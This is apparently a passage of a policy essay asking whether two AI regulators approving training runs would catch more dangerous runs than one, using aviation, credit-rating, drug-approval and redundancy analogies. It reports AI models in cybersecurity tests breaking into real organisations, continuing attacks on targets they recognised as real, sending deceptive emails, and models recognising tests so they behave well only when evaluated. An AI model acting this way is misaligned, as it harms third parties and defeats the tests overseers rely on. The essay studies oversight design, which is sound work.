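Europe, in turn, relied on the FAA. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that under an arrangement dating from May 2011, EASA had become progressively less involved in projects that the FAA had approved. According to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*, the two regulators normally accepted each other's assessments without investigating further. This was an open agreement between overstretched agencies, unlike the loafing in the control-room experiments. Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, said in AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019) that with a staff of 800 it was "simply impossible" to dissect every software analysis that manufacturers produce.

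The agreement, though, had much the same effect on the chance of catching MCAS as loafing would have had. When a reviewer accepts another's conclusion, its chance of missing a flaw that the other missed is close to 100%. The two approvals in 2017 amounted to less than two full reviews because the second regulator relied on the first and the first relied on the manufacturer.

More European staff might have helped less than expected, because the regulators also shared a rule. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the authorities reassess only the parts that it changed and the parts that those changes affect. The sensor that triggered MCAS was the same as on the previous 737, and nothing in the new design affected it, so it was not reassessed. The danger came from how the old sensor and the new software worked together. JATR calls this approach "harmonized" among the authorities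 and recommends that they revise it together. Even a fully independent European team could have overlooked the sensor if it followed the shared rule.

EASA changed its approach after the second crash. It banned the aircraft from European airspace on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it in the United States. According to Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety*, EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes, whatever the FAA concluded, and complete a broader independent review of the design. The regulators also had to understand the two accidents well enough, and pilots had to be adequately trained. EASA says about 20 of its experts worked on this for roughly 20 months.

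The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA about ten weeks later. Engineering News reports that EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA. The two regulators differed on smaller points. EASA issued its own directive instead of adopting the FAA's, and a directive to foreign airlines (EASA, 2021) barred the aircraft from RNP-AR, a demanding type of precision landing approach. At EASA's insistence, Boeing also promised further improvements to the aircraft.

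The 20 months of independent work may have added more than it appears. Boeing knew from 2019 that EASA would examine the design for itself and may have prepared a better fix for that reason, in which case much of the benefit came before either regulator decided. The FAA was also under intense scrutiny and probably worked far harder than it had in 2017. We cannot separate these effects in this case, but it shows that a regulator can go from accepting another's findings to making its own, and how much work that takes for a single aircraft.

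### Securities with more than one rating

In the years before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the highest last. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded the tranches for risk, and 70% to 85% of a typical deal received the top grade, AAA. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a high rating worked much like an approval. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

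Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested whether extra ratings had made a security safer. They recorded which of about 30,000 tranches the agencies had downgraded by January 2008. Other deals had bought these tranches as assets, and most were issued between 2004 and 2007.

| Agencies that rated the tranche | Share downgraded | Difference from two agencies, allowing for type and year |
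|---|---|---|
| One | 12.8% | 7.5 points higher |
| Two | 16.2% | – |
| Three | 21.8% | 2.7 points higher |

In the raw shares, downgrades were more common with each extra rating, but most of the tranches with one rating came from 2004 and 2005, before the worst mortgages, and sellers may have needed more ratings for the most complicated securities. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were the most likely to be downgraded. The 7.5-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.3. Among tranches that started at AAA, having one rating instead of two raised the chance of a downgrade by 13.8 points, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they set up the comparison differently. A third rating brought no clear gain in the full sample.

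The most likely reason single-rated tranches did badly is rating shopping. A bank could approach several agencies and use only the one with the most lenient standard. A second agency might therefore have rated a single-rated tranche lower, and any refusal to match the first rating left no record. S&P had rated about 70% of the single-rated tranches. In December 2005, after revising its method, it put 18 deals under review, 14 of which had no rating from another agency. If two ratings had been required, some of these deals would presumably have failed to qualify or needed a safer design. The ratings market is some of the better evidence that it matters whether both approvals are required or only one.

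But 86% of the tranches had two or three ratings, and the market still collapsed. Benmelech and Dlugosz therefore doubt that ratings shopping explains the collapse, and they put more weight on the agencies' models.

The models had to estimate how likely many mortgages were to default together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of mortgages default in a normal economy and 32% in a housing slump, which happens one time in ten, so the average default rate is 5%. A tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the mortgages in a large pool default. If each mortgage had an independent 5% chance of defaulting, this would practically never happen, and the tranche would deserve its AAA rating. But because defaults rise together in a slump, the tranche loses money one time in ten. The same mathematics applies to two reviewers who face cases of varying difficulty.

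The credit rating agencies' models underestimated how far house prices across the whole country could fall at once. S&P's model for pools of company debt assumed no correlation between firms in different industries. The agencies used similar types of model and made the same optimistic assumption about housing, though they had not copied one another's answers, since Moody's estimated expected losses and S&P estimated the probability of default. The correlation between their ratings was between 0.96 and 0.98. Moody's and S&P gave the same grade to about 70% of the tranches they both rated, and S&P and Fitch to 81%.

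Sellers also designed securities around the rating models. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite an account in which Moody's diversity requirement pushed managers to buy securities from other sectors, which encouraged the growth of pools that ended up concentrated in housing. On average, housing securities made up about 70% of the assets in the pools they studied. Similarly, AI developers who knew which evaluations both regulators used could, without any dishonesty, end up with models that pass those evaluations and fail elsewhere.

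Another study, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, casts doubt on the value of a second rating. It found that AAA tranches of collateralised debt obligations, which are pools made up largely of other securities, defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. It attributes this to "catering", in which an agency adjusts its own result to match a competitor's and keep the customer. The two agencies often disagreed in their assumptions, yet the AAA tranches they approved were typically the same size. The two studies used different securities and different measures, and neither is clearly the better guide. Investors paid more for tranches with two ratings, so the second approval made them more confident even though it may have added no safety.

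Neither AI regulator would depend on the developer for income, which removes the main motive for catering to developers. A government that wants to keep its AI industry at home could still press its regulator to be as permissive as the other.

### Medicines on both sides of the Atlantic

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) each decide whether a new medicine may be sold in their own market. In a joint analysis of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, the two agencies found that they had reached the same decision on more than nine in ten (Kashoki et al., 2020). When they disagreed, it was mostly over whether the drug worked, sometimes because they had read the same data differently and sometimes because the company had sent them different data.

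When two agencies agree, both may be right or both may be wrong, and a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of which. Suppose two agencies review the same 1,000 applications, 50 of them for unsafe drugs, and each approves all the safe drugs and wrongly approves 10 of the unsafe ones. If they miss different drugs about as often as chance would suggest, both approve 2 unsafe drugs and they agree on 98.4% of applications. If they miss exactly the same drugs, both approve 10 and they agree on 100%. Five times as many unsafe drugs get past both agencies, but the agreement rate rises by less than two points. For AI, where nobody may ever learn which approved runs were dangerous, a long record of agreement between two regulators would be poor evidence of whether the second was useful.

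*FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster procedures and that other regulators approved later. In 19 of the 28 European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of the analysis. So the agencies made their own judgments, but the shared trials limited how independent those judgments could be. The study covered only drugs that the later regulators approved, so it cannot show how often one of them refused a drug that the FDA had approved.

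The second regulator often knows the first one's decision. In *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*, the FDA decided first on 15 of 17 drugs that both agencies approved, by a median of 363 days. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found a much smaller gap for medicines in general, averaging about five weeks for drugs that both approved between 2013 and 2023. A later regulator may feel pressure to follow, but it can also learn from patients who are already taking the drug. If two AI regulators must both approve a run before training begins, the second would face the same pressure without any evidence of that kind.

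### Thalidomide, where one regulator held out

The best-known case of a second regulator stopping a harmful product is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, the drug had been on sale in Europe for three years and was available in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer. Scientific American's *The Devil in the Details, Chapter One* says her supervisors expected her to rubber-stamp it.

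According to Smithsonian Magazine, a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA let 60 days pass without objecting. The agency had only seven full-time reviewers and four part-time ones, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey asked for better evidence when the 60 days were nearly up, and she rejected the second set of studies as flawed too. She understood the company's frustration at the delay, but in her view "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs". John Swann, an FDA historian quoted by The World (2013), thought the company's evidence looked more like testimonials than science.

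Kelsey refused to approve the drug because Merrell had not proved that it was safe. She did not know about the birth defects, and at first she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe. In early 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in long-term users, which gave her a stronger reason to wait. Doctors abroad connected the drug with birth defects later that year. The breast-screening results suggest that a second reviewer cannot find a danger that the evidence does not show. But a reviewer who requires proof of safety, as Kelsey did, can stop a danger without identifying it, provided that the gaps in the evidence are visible.

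Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is better evidence for having a strict regulator than for having two. Britain and West Germany, where the drug sold widely, did not at the time require a regulator to approve a medicine's safety before sale, so she was in effect its first serious reviewer. Her refusal also did not protect everyone, since some American women received the drug in the company's trials.

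People also remember the case because of how it turned out. If thalidomide had been harmless, the same refusal would have looked like obstruction, and nobody would have counted it. Requiring proof of safety will block some safe products, and it would probably block more safe training runs than safe drugs, because a drug company can run another trial but a developer cannot test a model before training it.

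## How similar would two AI regulators' mistakes be?

Two AI regulators' mistakes would probably be quite similar, because most of what they could learn about a training run before it starts would come from the same few sources. Nobody has measured how often one AI regulator would miss a dangerous run, or how often two would miss the same one, because that would take a set of proposed runs already sorted into dangerous and safe, and no such set exists.

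The closest thing to a trial of two-regulator review came in 2024, when the American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 model. NIST, the American standards agency, published selected findings from both institutes. The National Security Agency helped the American institute with its cyberattack tests, and the National Institutes of Health helped with its biological ones. In the areas they tested, o1 largely matched the comparison models. But neither institute had to approve anything, and the published findings cannot show which dangers both missed.

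### The evidence both would read

Both regulators would receive the same safety case from the developer, and it would omit any danger the developer had overlooked. Some American states are already moving towards this kind of overlap. Ziosi et al. (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that under California's frontier AI law companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Companies have this role partly because they hold much of the relevant expertise. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks, so three states could end up checking evidence written by the same companies.

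Tests of the developer's previous model can mislead both authorities about the new run, even if each authority runs its own tests with its own staff and methods. If a dangerous ability appears only at the scale of the new run, the previous model does not have it, and both sets of tests will correctly find no sign of it.

A contractor's earlier verdict can mislead in the same way. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for their developers, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not pose a significant risk as tools for cyberattacks, partly because the models sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. That may have been fair for those two models, but it would have been a poor guide to the models that broke into real companies a year later.

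A benchmark, or standard set of test problems, has the same gaps for everyone who uses it. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and has since added benchmarks that measure how well a model finds new software vulnerabilities. Two regulators who relied on such scores would learn a lot about a model's ability to break into software but little about, for example, its ability to deceive the people who maintain that software.

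The pool of experts is also small. METR is one of OpenAI's inside assessors and, in July 2026, was also discussing an independent review of Anthropic's testing accidents. Of the 18 people whom Ziosi and colleagues list as writers or advisers, one had moved to Anthropic by publication, one to OpenAI and one to California's emergency services office. Another works at Transluce, which also assesses OpenAI's systems. None of this is improper, but if the staff of both authorities learned the subject from the same colleagues, they will probably find the same cases hard.

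Finally, nobody can say with confidence what a new run will produce. In The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, says even the makers admit they do not fully know what their latest models can do. Extra staff at either regulator would not remove that uncertainty. The mistakes it leads to depend on what the regulators do when unsure. If both give the developer the benefit of the doubt, they will approve the same dangerous runs. If both refuse until they have proof of safety, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, they will mostly block the same safe ones.

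### One contractor and four developers

In 2026 a fault at one testing company, Irregular, affected four of the largest developers. In Irregular's "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a simulated company and retrieve hidden information. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but some had one and broke into real organisations.

Anthropic made the first disclosure, on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that gained access to three organisations. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website in the same way. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another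 company during testing* reported a statement in which Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported Google's confirmation that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in a public repository.

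Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, whose fictional company name matched a real domain that Irregular's engineers had failed to spot. But Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios, so the name can explain only part of what happened. All three incidents involved the open connection. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) counts the Hugging Face breach among the Irregular cases, but OpenAI says it was separate.

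The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, but the evidence went unnoticed in its logs until July. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to review its own records, and by the end of the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and the other affected developers knew by the end of the month.

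Four developers with large security teams, plus the contractor, had therefore all missed the same problem. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Perhaps each relied on the other, but the problem was also hard to spot. It occurred in only six of Anthropic's runs, about one in 23,500. Irregular adds that the break-ins usually came hundreds of steps into a simulation, in logs already full of deliberate attacks.

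This was a failure of containment, and nothing suggests that it made a dangerous model look safe. But a mistake in how Irregular scores its tests could spread in the same way, because all four developers would pass on the results. If two regulators each asked a developer for an outside evaluation, both might receive the same report from Irregular, a company of about 45 people that says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests.

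Confidentiality can also keep both regulators ignorant of the same fact. The Irish Times reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and decided that it did not need to disclose them because the companies had suffered no damage. A regulator could have asked Irregular instead, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August the company would not tell a reporter whether it had other affected clients. Anyone who relied on public statements would have known about only three of the four developers from 5 August, when Meta confirmed its incident, until Google confirmed its own a little over six weeks later.

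### Models that recognise a test

Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, which is no longer a safe assumption. In 2025 experiments, leading models could tell test conversations from ordinary ones well above chance, though less reliably than people could. Developers have also reported statements in models' written reasoning that a situation looked like a test. The results vary with the model and the kind of test, so a regulator cannot use them to predict how often a new model would recognize a test.

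Anthropic's three incidents show how much can depend on this judgment. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package as part of its exercise. It had first reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on anyway, in two of them reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

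These models mistook reality for a test. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may look more dangerous in tests than it would be in use, which would lead to false refusals. It is worse for regulators if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, then behaves differently afterwards. Anthropic saw no sign in these runs of a model pursuing goals of its own. However, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned more generally that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions, and that it is unclear whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

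A model of that kind would mislead both regulators at once, because the cause lies in the model and has nothing to do with who is testing it. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that one dangerous model in five behaves well in every test it meets, and that each regulator misses 10% of the others, independently. Each regulator then misses 28% of dangerous models:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

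If all their misses were independent, both would miss about 8%. In fact both miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208, or about 21%.

As with other shared faults, better ordinary tests would barely lower this figure. A second set of tests would help only if the model recognised one regulator's tests but not the other's.

More realistic tests would be harder to recognise but also riskier. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to simulate attacks faithfully, because real attackers have it. Two regulators would face the same trade-off and might well resolve it in the same way.

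Because approval comes before training, the regulators can test only earlier models, and the new model's abilities have to be forecast. If an earlier model had hidden an ability, the developer's forecast would start from too low a figure, and both regulators would read that forecast.

### AI tools that fail on the same questions

Regulators will probably use language models to read applications. Irregular says its tests produce too much data for people to review entirely by hand, though some manual review remains necessary. If each regulator used a model from a different company, the models might make different mistakes.

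In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 33% on Helm. The actual averages were 42% and 60%.

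Models from different companies agreed on their errors only slightly less often than models from the same company did. The gap was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where their regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers.

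Kim and colleagues calculate these percentages only from questions that both models got wrong, but a regulator needs the conditional miss rate, which is how often the second tool fails when the first has failed. If the tools can only recommend approval or refusal, there is just one wrong answer, so two tools that are both wrong always choose the same one, however often they fail together.

Other work comes closer to measuring what regulators need to know. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect only about three such questions, even if every model failed 80% of the time. Some of the 160 may have wrong answers in the key, but two regulators using the same benchmark would share those errors.

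Newer models show the same pattern, at least in one narrow field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If each model had independently got half of the questions wrong, all 15 would have failed together on about one in 33,000.

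That result is less discouraging for dual approval, where one correct objection is enough to stop an unsafe run, than for majority voting. But a regulator that refused a run whenever any of 15 tools objected would also block many safe runs.

A related problem arises when one model marks another's work, as it would if a regulator's tool assessed answers from a developer's model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity for this purpose. It takes how often two models agree and allows for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

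similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Without a correction for accuracy, accurate models always look similar, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

Goel and colleagues asked models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and open form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the others. Nine "judge" models decided whether 39 models' open-form answers were right, without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the link remained after allowing for accuracy (the correlations then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model's true accuracy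 was higher (51% against 41%).

Kim and colleagues also found this effect. The models they used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. If a developer used its own model to draft parts of a safety case, a regulator's tool built on a model from the same family might be especially likely to miss the draft's mistakes.

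Both teams also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Better tools would therefore help each regulator miss fewer dangers, but the dangers one regulator missed would increasingly be ones the other missed too. Neither team tested models on safety cases, and most of their questions had a single known answer, unlike forecasts.

People would still make the final decision, but a shared tool can direct their attention. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the dangers in an application, and a regulator's staff recognise 95% of the dangers it flags but only 20% of the rest. Each regulator then misses 20% of dangers. If the two used separate tools that failed independently, 4% of dangers would get past both regulators. If they used the same tool, 13% would, even if their staff worked independently.

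### What outside testers have found

Outside testers have still found things that developers had not reported. The best example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested o1 before it was renamed. In July 2026 it ran its own cyberattack exercises on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it documented 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated software maintainers and sent deceptive emails. AISI's researchers regard the 19 as a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates the variety.

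OpenAI learned of its model's part in this from AISI on 3 August. AISI had noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the evaluation, and contained the activity within about an hour. The break-ins in Irregular's tests, by contrast, went unnoticed for months. Irregular also told OpenAI about a break-in that OpenAI had not reported, although Irregular's own mistake had made it possible.

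Government testers have also worked on developers' safeguards. According to OpenAI, the American institute, now called CAISI, examined the security of the company's AI agents, and in May 2025 AISI began trying to break the company's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said that CAISI's work was already benefiting users. A company has reasons to praise its partners, but both exercises gave OpenAI outside scrutiny of protections it had built.

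The July cases support both sides of the argument. AISI used its own staff and exercises, and it caught behaviour that the developers had not reported. Yet its setup had a weakness much like Irregular's. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools, but had not told them which uses of the connection were allowed. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were off limits would probably have prevented its own incidents as well. Two organisations in different countries underestimated what a model would do with an internet connection, and AISI began its exercise four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

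### When the second reviewer cannot get the model

AISI could find these things only because the developers had given it their models, which no law requires them to do. Within weeks it lost some of that access, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

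Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports an unnamed senior official's explanation that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Washington reportedly wanted time to make American systems secure before partners received the models, which is a reasonable concern when a model is good at cyberattacks. The request also meant that AISI would start testing later than its American counterpart, and would depend on the American government for when it could start.

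The administration soon dropped the request, according to a Reuters account of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the public evidence for both the request and its reversal is press reporting based largely on unnamed sources.

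An international body with a vote on training runs would be in a stronger position than AISI because it could refuse any run it was not allowed to examine. But it would face pressure from the same source. A government that wanted a run to go ahead could cite national security to keep foreign inspectors away from the developer's earlier models, then urge them to base their decision on the documents and the national regulator's findings. If the body gave in, it would be relying on another regulator's review, as Europe's aviation regulator largely did with the 737 MAX in 2017.

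## Would one better-funded regulator do better than two?

A government that pays for a second review could instead spend the money on making the first one more thorough. A fairer comparison of one regulator with two therefore holds total effort fixed. Otherwise the second approval looks better than it is, because it brings extra work as well as a second opinion. With the same total effort, two regulators do better than one only if they overlook different things, and they block more safe runs. The better argument for having two is political, because even a well-funded regulator can give way to pressure.

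### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose that a reviewer who spends effort x on an application has a miss rate of

f + (1 − f) × exp(−ax)

The blind spot, f, is the share of dangerous runs that the reviewer would approve however long it worked. The reviewer can detect the rest, but after x hours it still misses a share exp(−ax) of them. Each extra hour cuts that share by the same proportion, and a larger a means a larger cut.

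As an invented example, let f be 5%, and let the whole budget (x = 1) cut the misses among detectable dangers to 5%. One regulator with the whole budget then misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

If two regulators each get half the budget, each misses √0.05 = 22.4% of detectable dangers, and 26.2% of all dangerous runs once its blind spot is included. If they have the same blind spot, both miss the 5% of runs in it, and both miss 22.4% × 22.4% = 5% of the detectable ones. The joint miss rate is again 9.75%, so two half-budget reviews catch the same share of dangerous runs as one full-budget review. This holds even if some dangers are much harder to detect than others, as long as both regulators find the same ones hard.

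If their blind spots are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.262 × 0.262, or 6.9%. The improvement over a single regulator is

f(1 − f)(1 − s)²

where s is the share of detectable dangers that a regulator misses on half the budget. This is never negative, but it is zero if there are no blind spots, so all of the gain comes from the regulators being different. If half of each blind spot is common to both, the joint miss rate is 8.2%.

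| Total budget | One regulator, or two with the same blind spot | Two with independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 26.2% | 24.9% |
| Full | 9.75% | 6.9% |
| Double | 5.2% | 0.95% |

Differences between the regulators matter more as the budget grows. On a small budget, most misses come from lack of time, and a second regulator adds no more time than the first would gain from the same money. On a large budget, nearly all misses come from the blind spot, and no amount of money brings a single regulator's miss rate below 5%.

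A well-funded regulator could try to reproduce the differences between two regulators by setting up two teams that use separate methods and don't see each other's work. If blind spots came only from methods and training, this would give the full benefit of those differences without a second institution. But both teams would answer to the same director and the same government, which could give them shared blind spots.

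### Start-up costs, scarce experts and new money

The model assumes that every hour goes into finding dangers. In practice, a reviewer must first read the safety case and learn how the developer works, and two regulators must each do this. If this preparation takes each of them a tenth of the total budget, two regulators with independent blind spots have almost no advantage, missing 11.3% of dangers against 11.4% for one regulator. If it takes each of them 15%, two regulators do worse, missing 14.7% against 12.4%.

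The model also assumes that the second regulator's staff are as good as the first's. Few people can judge a frontier training run, and a new body might have to choose from those the developers and the national regulator had not hired. If its staff found dangers half as fast as the first's, the two regulators would together miss 13.1% of dangers on a split budget, even with independent blind spots.

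The total budget may not be fixed, which favours having two regulators. Other countries might pay for an international body when they would never pay for America's regulator, and some experts might work for it who would not, or could not, work for a foreign government. If it brought a second full budget, the joint miss rate would fall from 9.75% to 0.95% with independent blind spots and to 5.2% with shared ones. The gain would be smaller if the national government free-rode on the new body by cutting its own regulator's funding.

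Military planners face much the same choice. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, work out when it pays to send a second unit on a mission that needs only one success. If each unit succeeds with probability p, success is worth V, and a unit costs C, a second independent unit is worth sending when

p(1 − p)V > C

because it matters only when the first unit fails and the second succeeds. If the second always succeeds where the first fails, the condition loosens to (1 − p)V > C. With p at 90%, a second unit is worth up to 0.09V if it is independent and 0.10V if it covers the first one's failures perfectly. It is worth nothing if it fails whenever the first does. Regulators who are already good therefore have little to gain from being better than independent and a lot to lose from being similar.

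Blanken and Lepore distinguish expanded capacity, which means adding more of the same kind of unit, from "mission overlap", in which different kinds of unit could each do the whole job. Their example of overlap is America's nuclear arsenal, which is spread across bombers, submarines and land-based missiles so that no single enemy tactic can defeat all three. More funding for a national regulator would expand capacity, while an international body is worth its cost mainly if it provides mission overlap.

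They also give examples of waste. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Army each built a medium-range missile, and a general compared the difference to that between a Ford and a Chevrolet. They think expanding the existing special forces would have been far cheaper than giving the Marine Corps its own special operations command in 2005. An international AI body that hired similar people to run similar tests would be open to the same criticism.

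### The safe runs that a second veto blocks

The comparison also depends on how often regulators reject safe training runs, not only on how often they miss dangerous ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines the errors of individual reviewers, who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. It calls the structure a hierarchy if every reviewer must accept a project before it goes ahead, and a polyarchy if any one reviewer can accept it. Dual approval is a hierarchy in this sense, although neither regulator is the other's superior.

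Suppose again that two regulators each err independently on 10% of safe runs and 10% of dangerous ones. A polyarchy starts 99% of safe runs and 19% of dangerous ones, a single regulator starts 90% and 10%, and a hierarchy starts 81% and 1%. Adding a second regulator with a veto therefore lowers both of the single regulator's rates by nine percentage points. In the earlier scenario, developers propose 20 runs a year, two of them dangerous, so the second veto blocks about 1.6 more safe runs a year and 0.18 more dangerous ones, or nine safe runs for every dangerous one. It is worth having only if a dangerous run does more than nine times as much harm as a safe run does good.

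That test is probably easy to pass if "dangerous" means posing a risk of catastrophe, but it is harder if the word covers any model that might cause moderate harm.

The number of safe runs blocked for each additional dangerous run stopped rises steeply with each further veto. A third independent regulator would block 81 more safe runs for every additional dangerous run it stopped. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many reviewers an organisation should have, weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

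If the regulators' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5 for both misses and false refusals, the second regulator blocks half as many additional safe runs and stops half as many additional dangerous ones as it would if their errors were independent. It therefore still blocks nine safe runs for every dangerous one it stops, but its running costs bring less benefit because it changes fewer decisions. The ratio rises if the regulators' misses are more correlated than their false refusals, as happened with the English breast-screening readers, who missed the same cancers but raised different false alarms. With ρ at 0.5 for misses and 0.25 for false refusals, the ratio is 13.5 to one.

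Giving one regulator more money does not force this trade-off, because a reviewer who understands an application better should approve fewer dangerous runs and refuse fewer safe ones. Splitting the budget may lead to more mistakes. Suppose a regulator with half the budget refuses 20% of safe runs instead of 10%, because it has no time to clear up its doubts. Two such regulators would block 36% of safe runs if they erred independently. They might instead approve runs when in doubt, and each would then approve more of the dangerous runs.

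### Reviewers who loosen their standards

So far we have assumed that each regulator judges an application as it would if it were deciding alone. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that people who must decide unanimously have a reason to judge differently. When a jury needs every vote to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that, in the only situation where their vote matters, everyone else has seen evidence of guilt, and may then vote to convict despite private doubts. If all the jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can convict more innocent people.

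The same reasoning applies to two regulators. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous, and each regulator's evidence independently points the right way 90% of the time. The national regulator sees a warning sign in 90 of the dangerous runs and 90 of the safe ones, so half the runs with a warning sign are dangerous. But refusing one of them makes a difference only if the international body would approve it. The international body would approve 9 of the 90 dangerous runs and 81 of the 90 safe ones, so only one in ten of the runs where the national regulator's refusal matters is dangerous. A regulator prepared to accept a risk of one in five would refuse a run with a warning sign if it were deciding alone, but approve it under dual approval.

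Once both regulators do this, each one's approval is weaker evidence of safety to the other, which limits how often they approve runs despite a warning sign. With a tolerance of one in five, their choices are consistent with each other when each approves one in seven of the runs in which it sees a warning sign. The joint miss rate is then 5.2% instead of 1%. With a tolerance of two in five, each approves three in five such runs, and 41% of dangerous runs start, about four times as many as a single regulator would allow.

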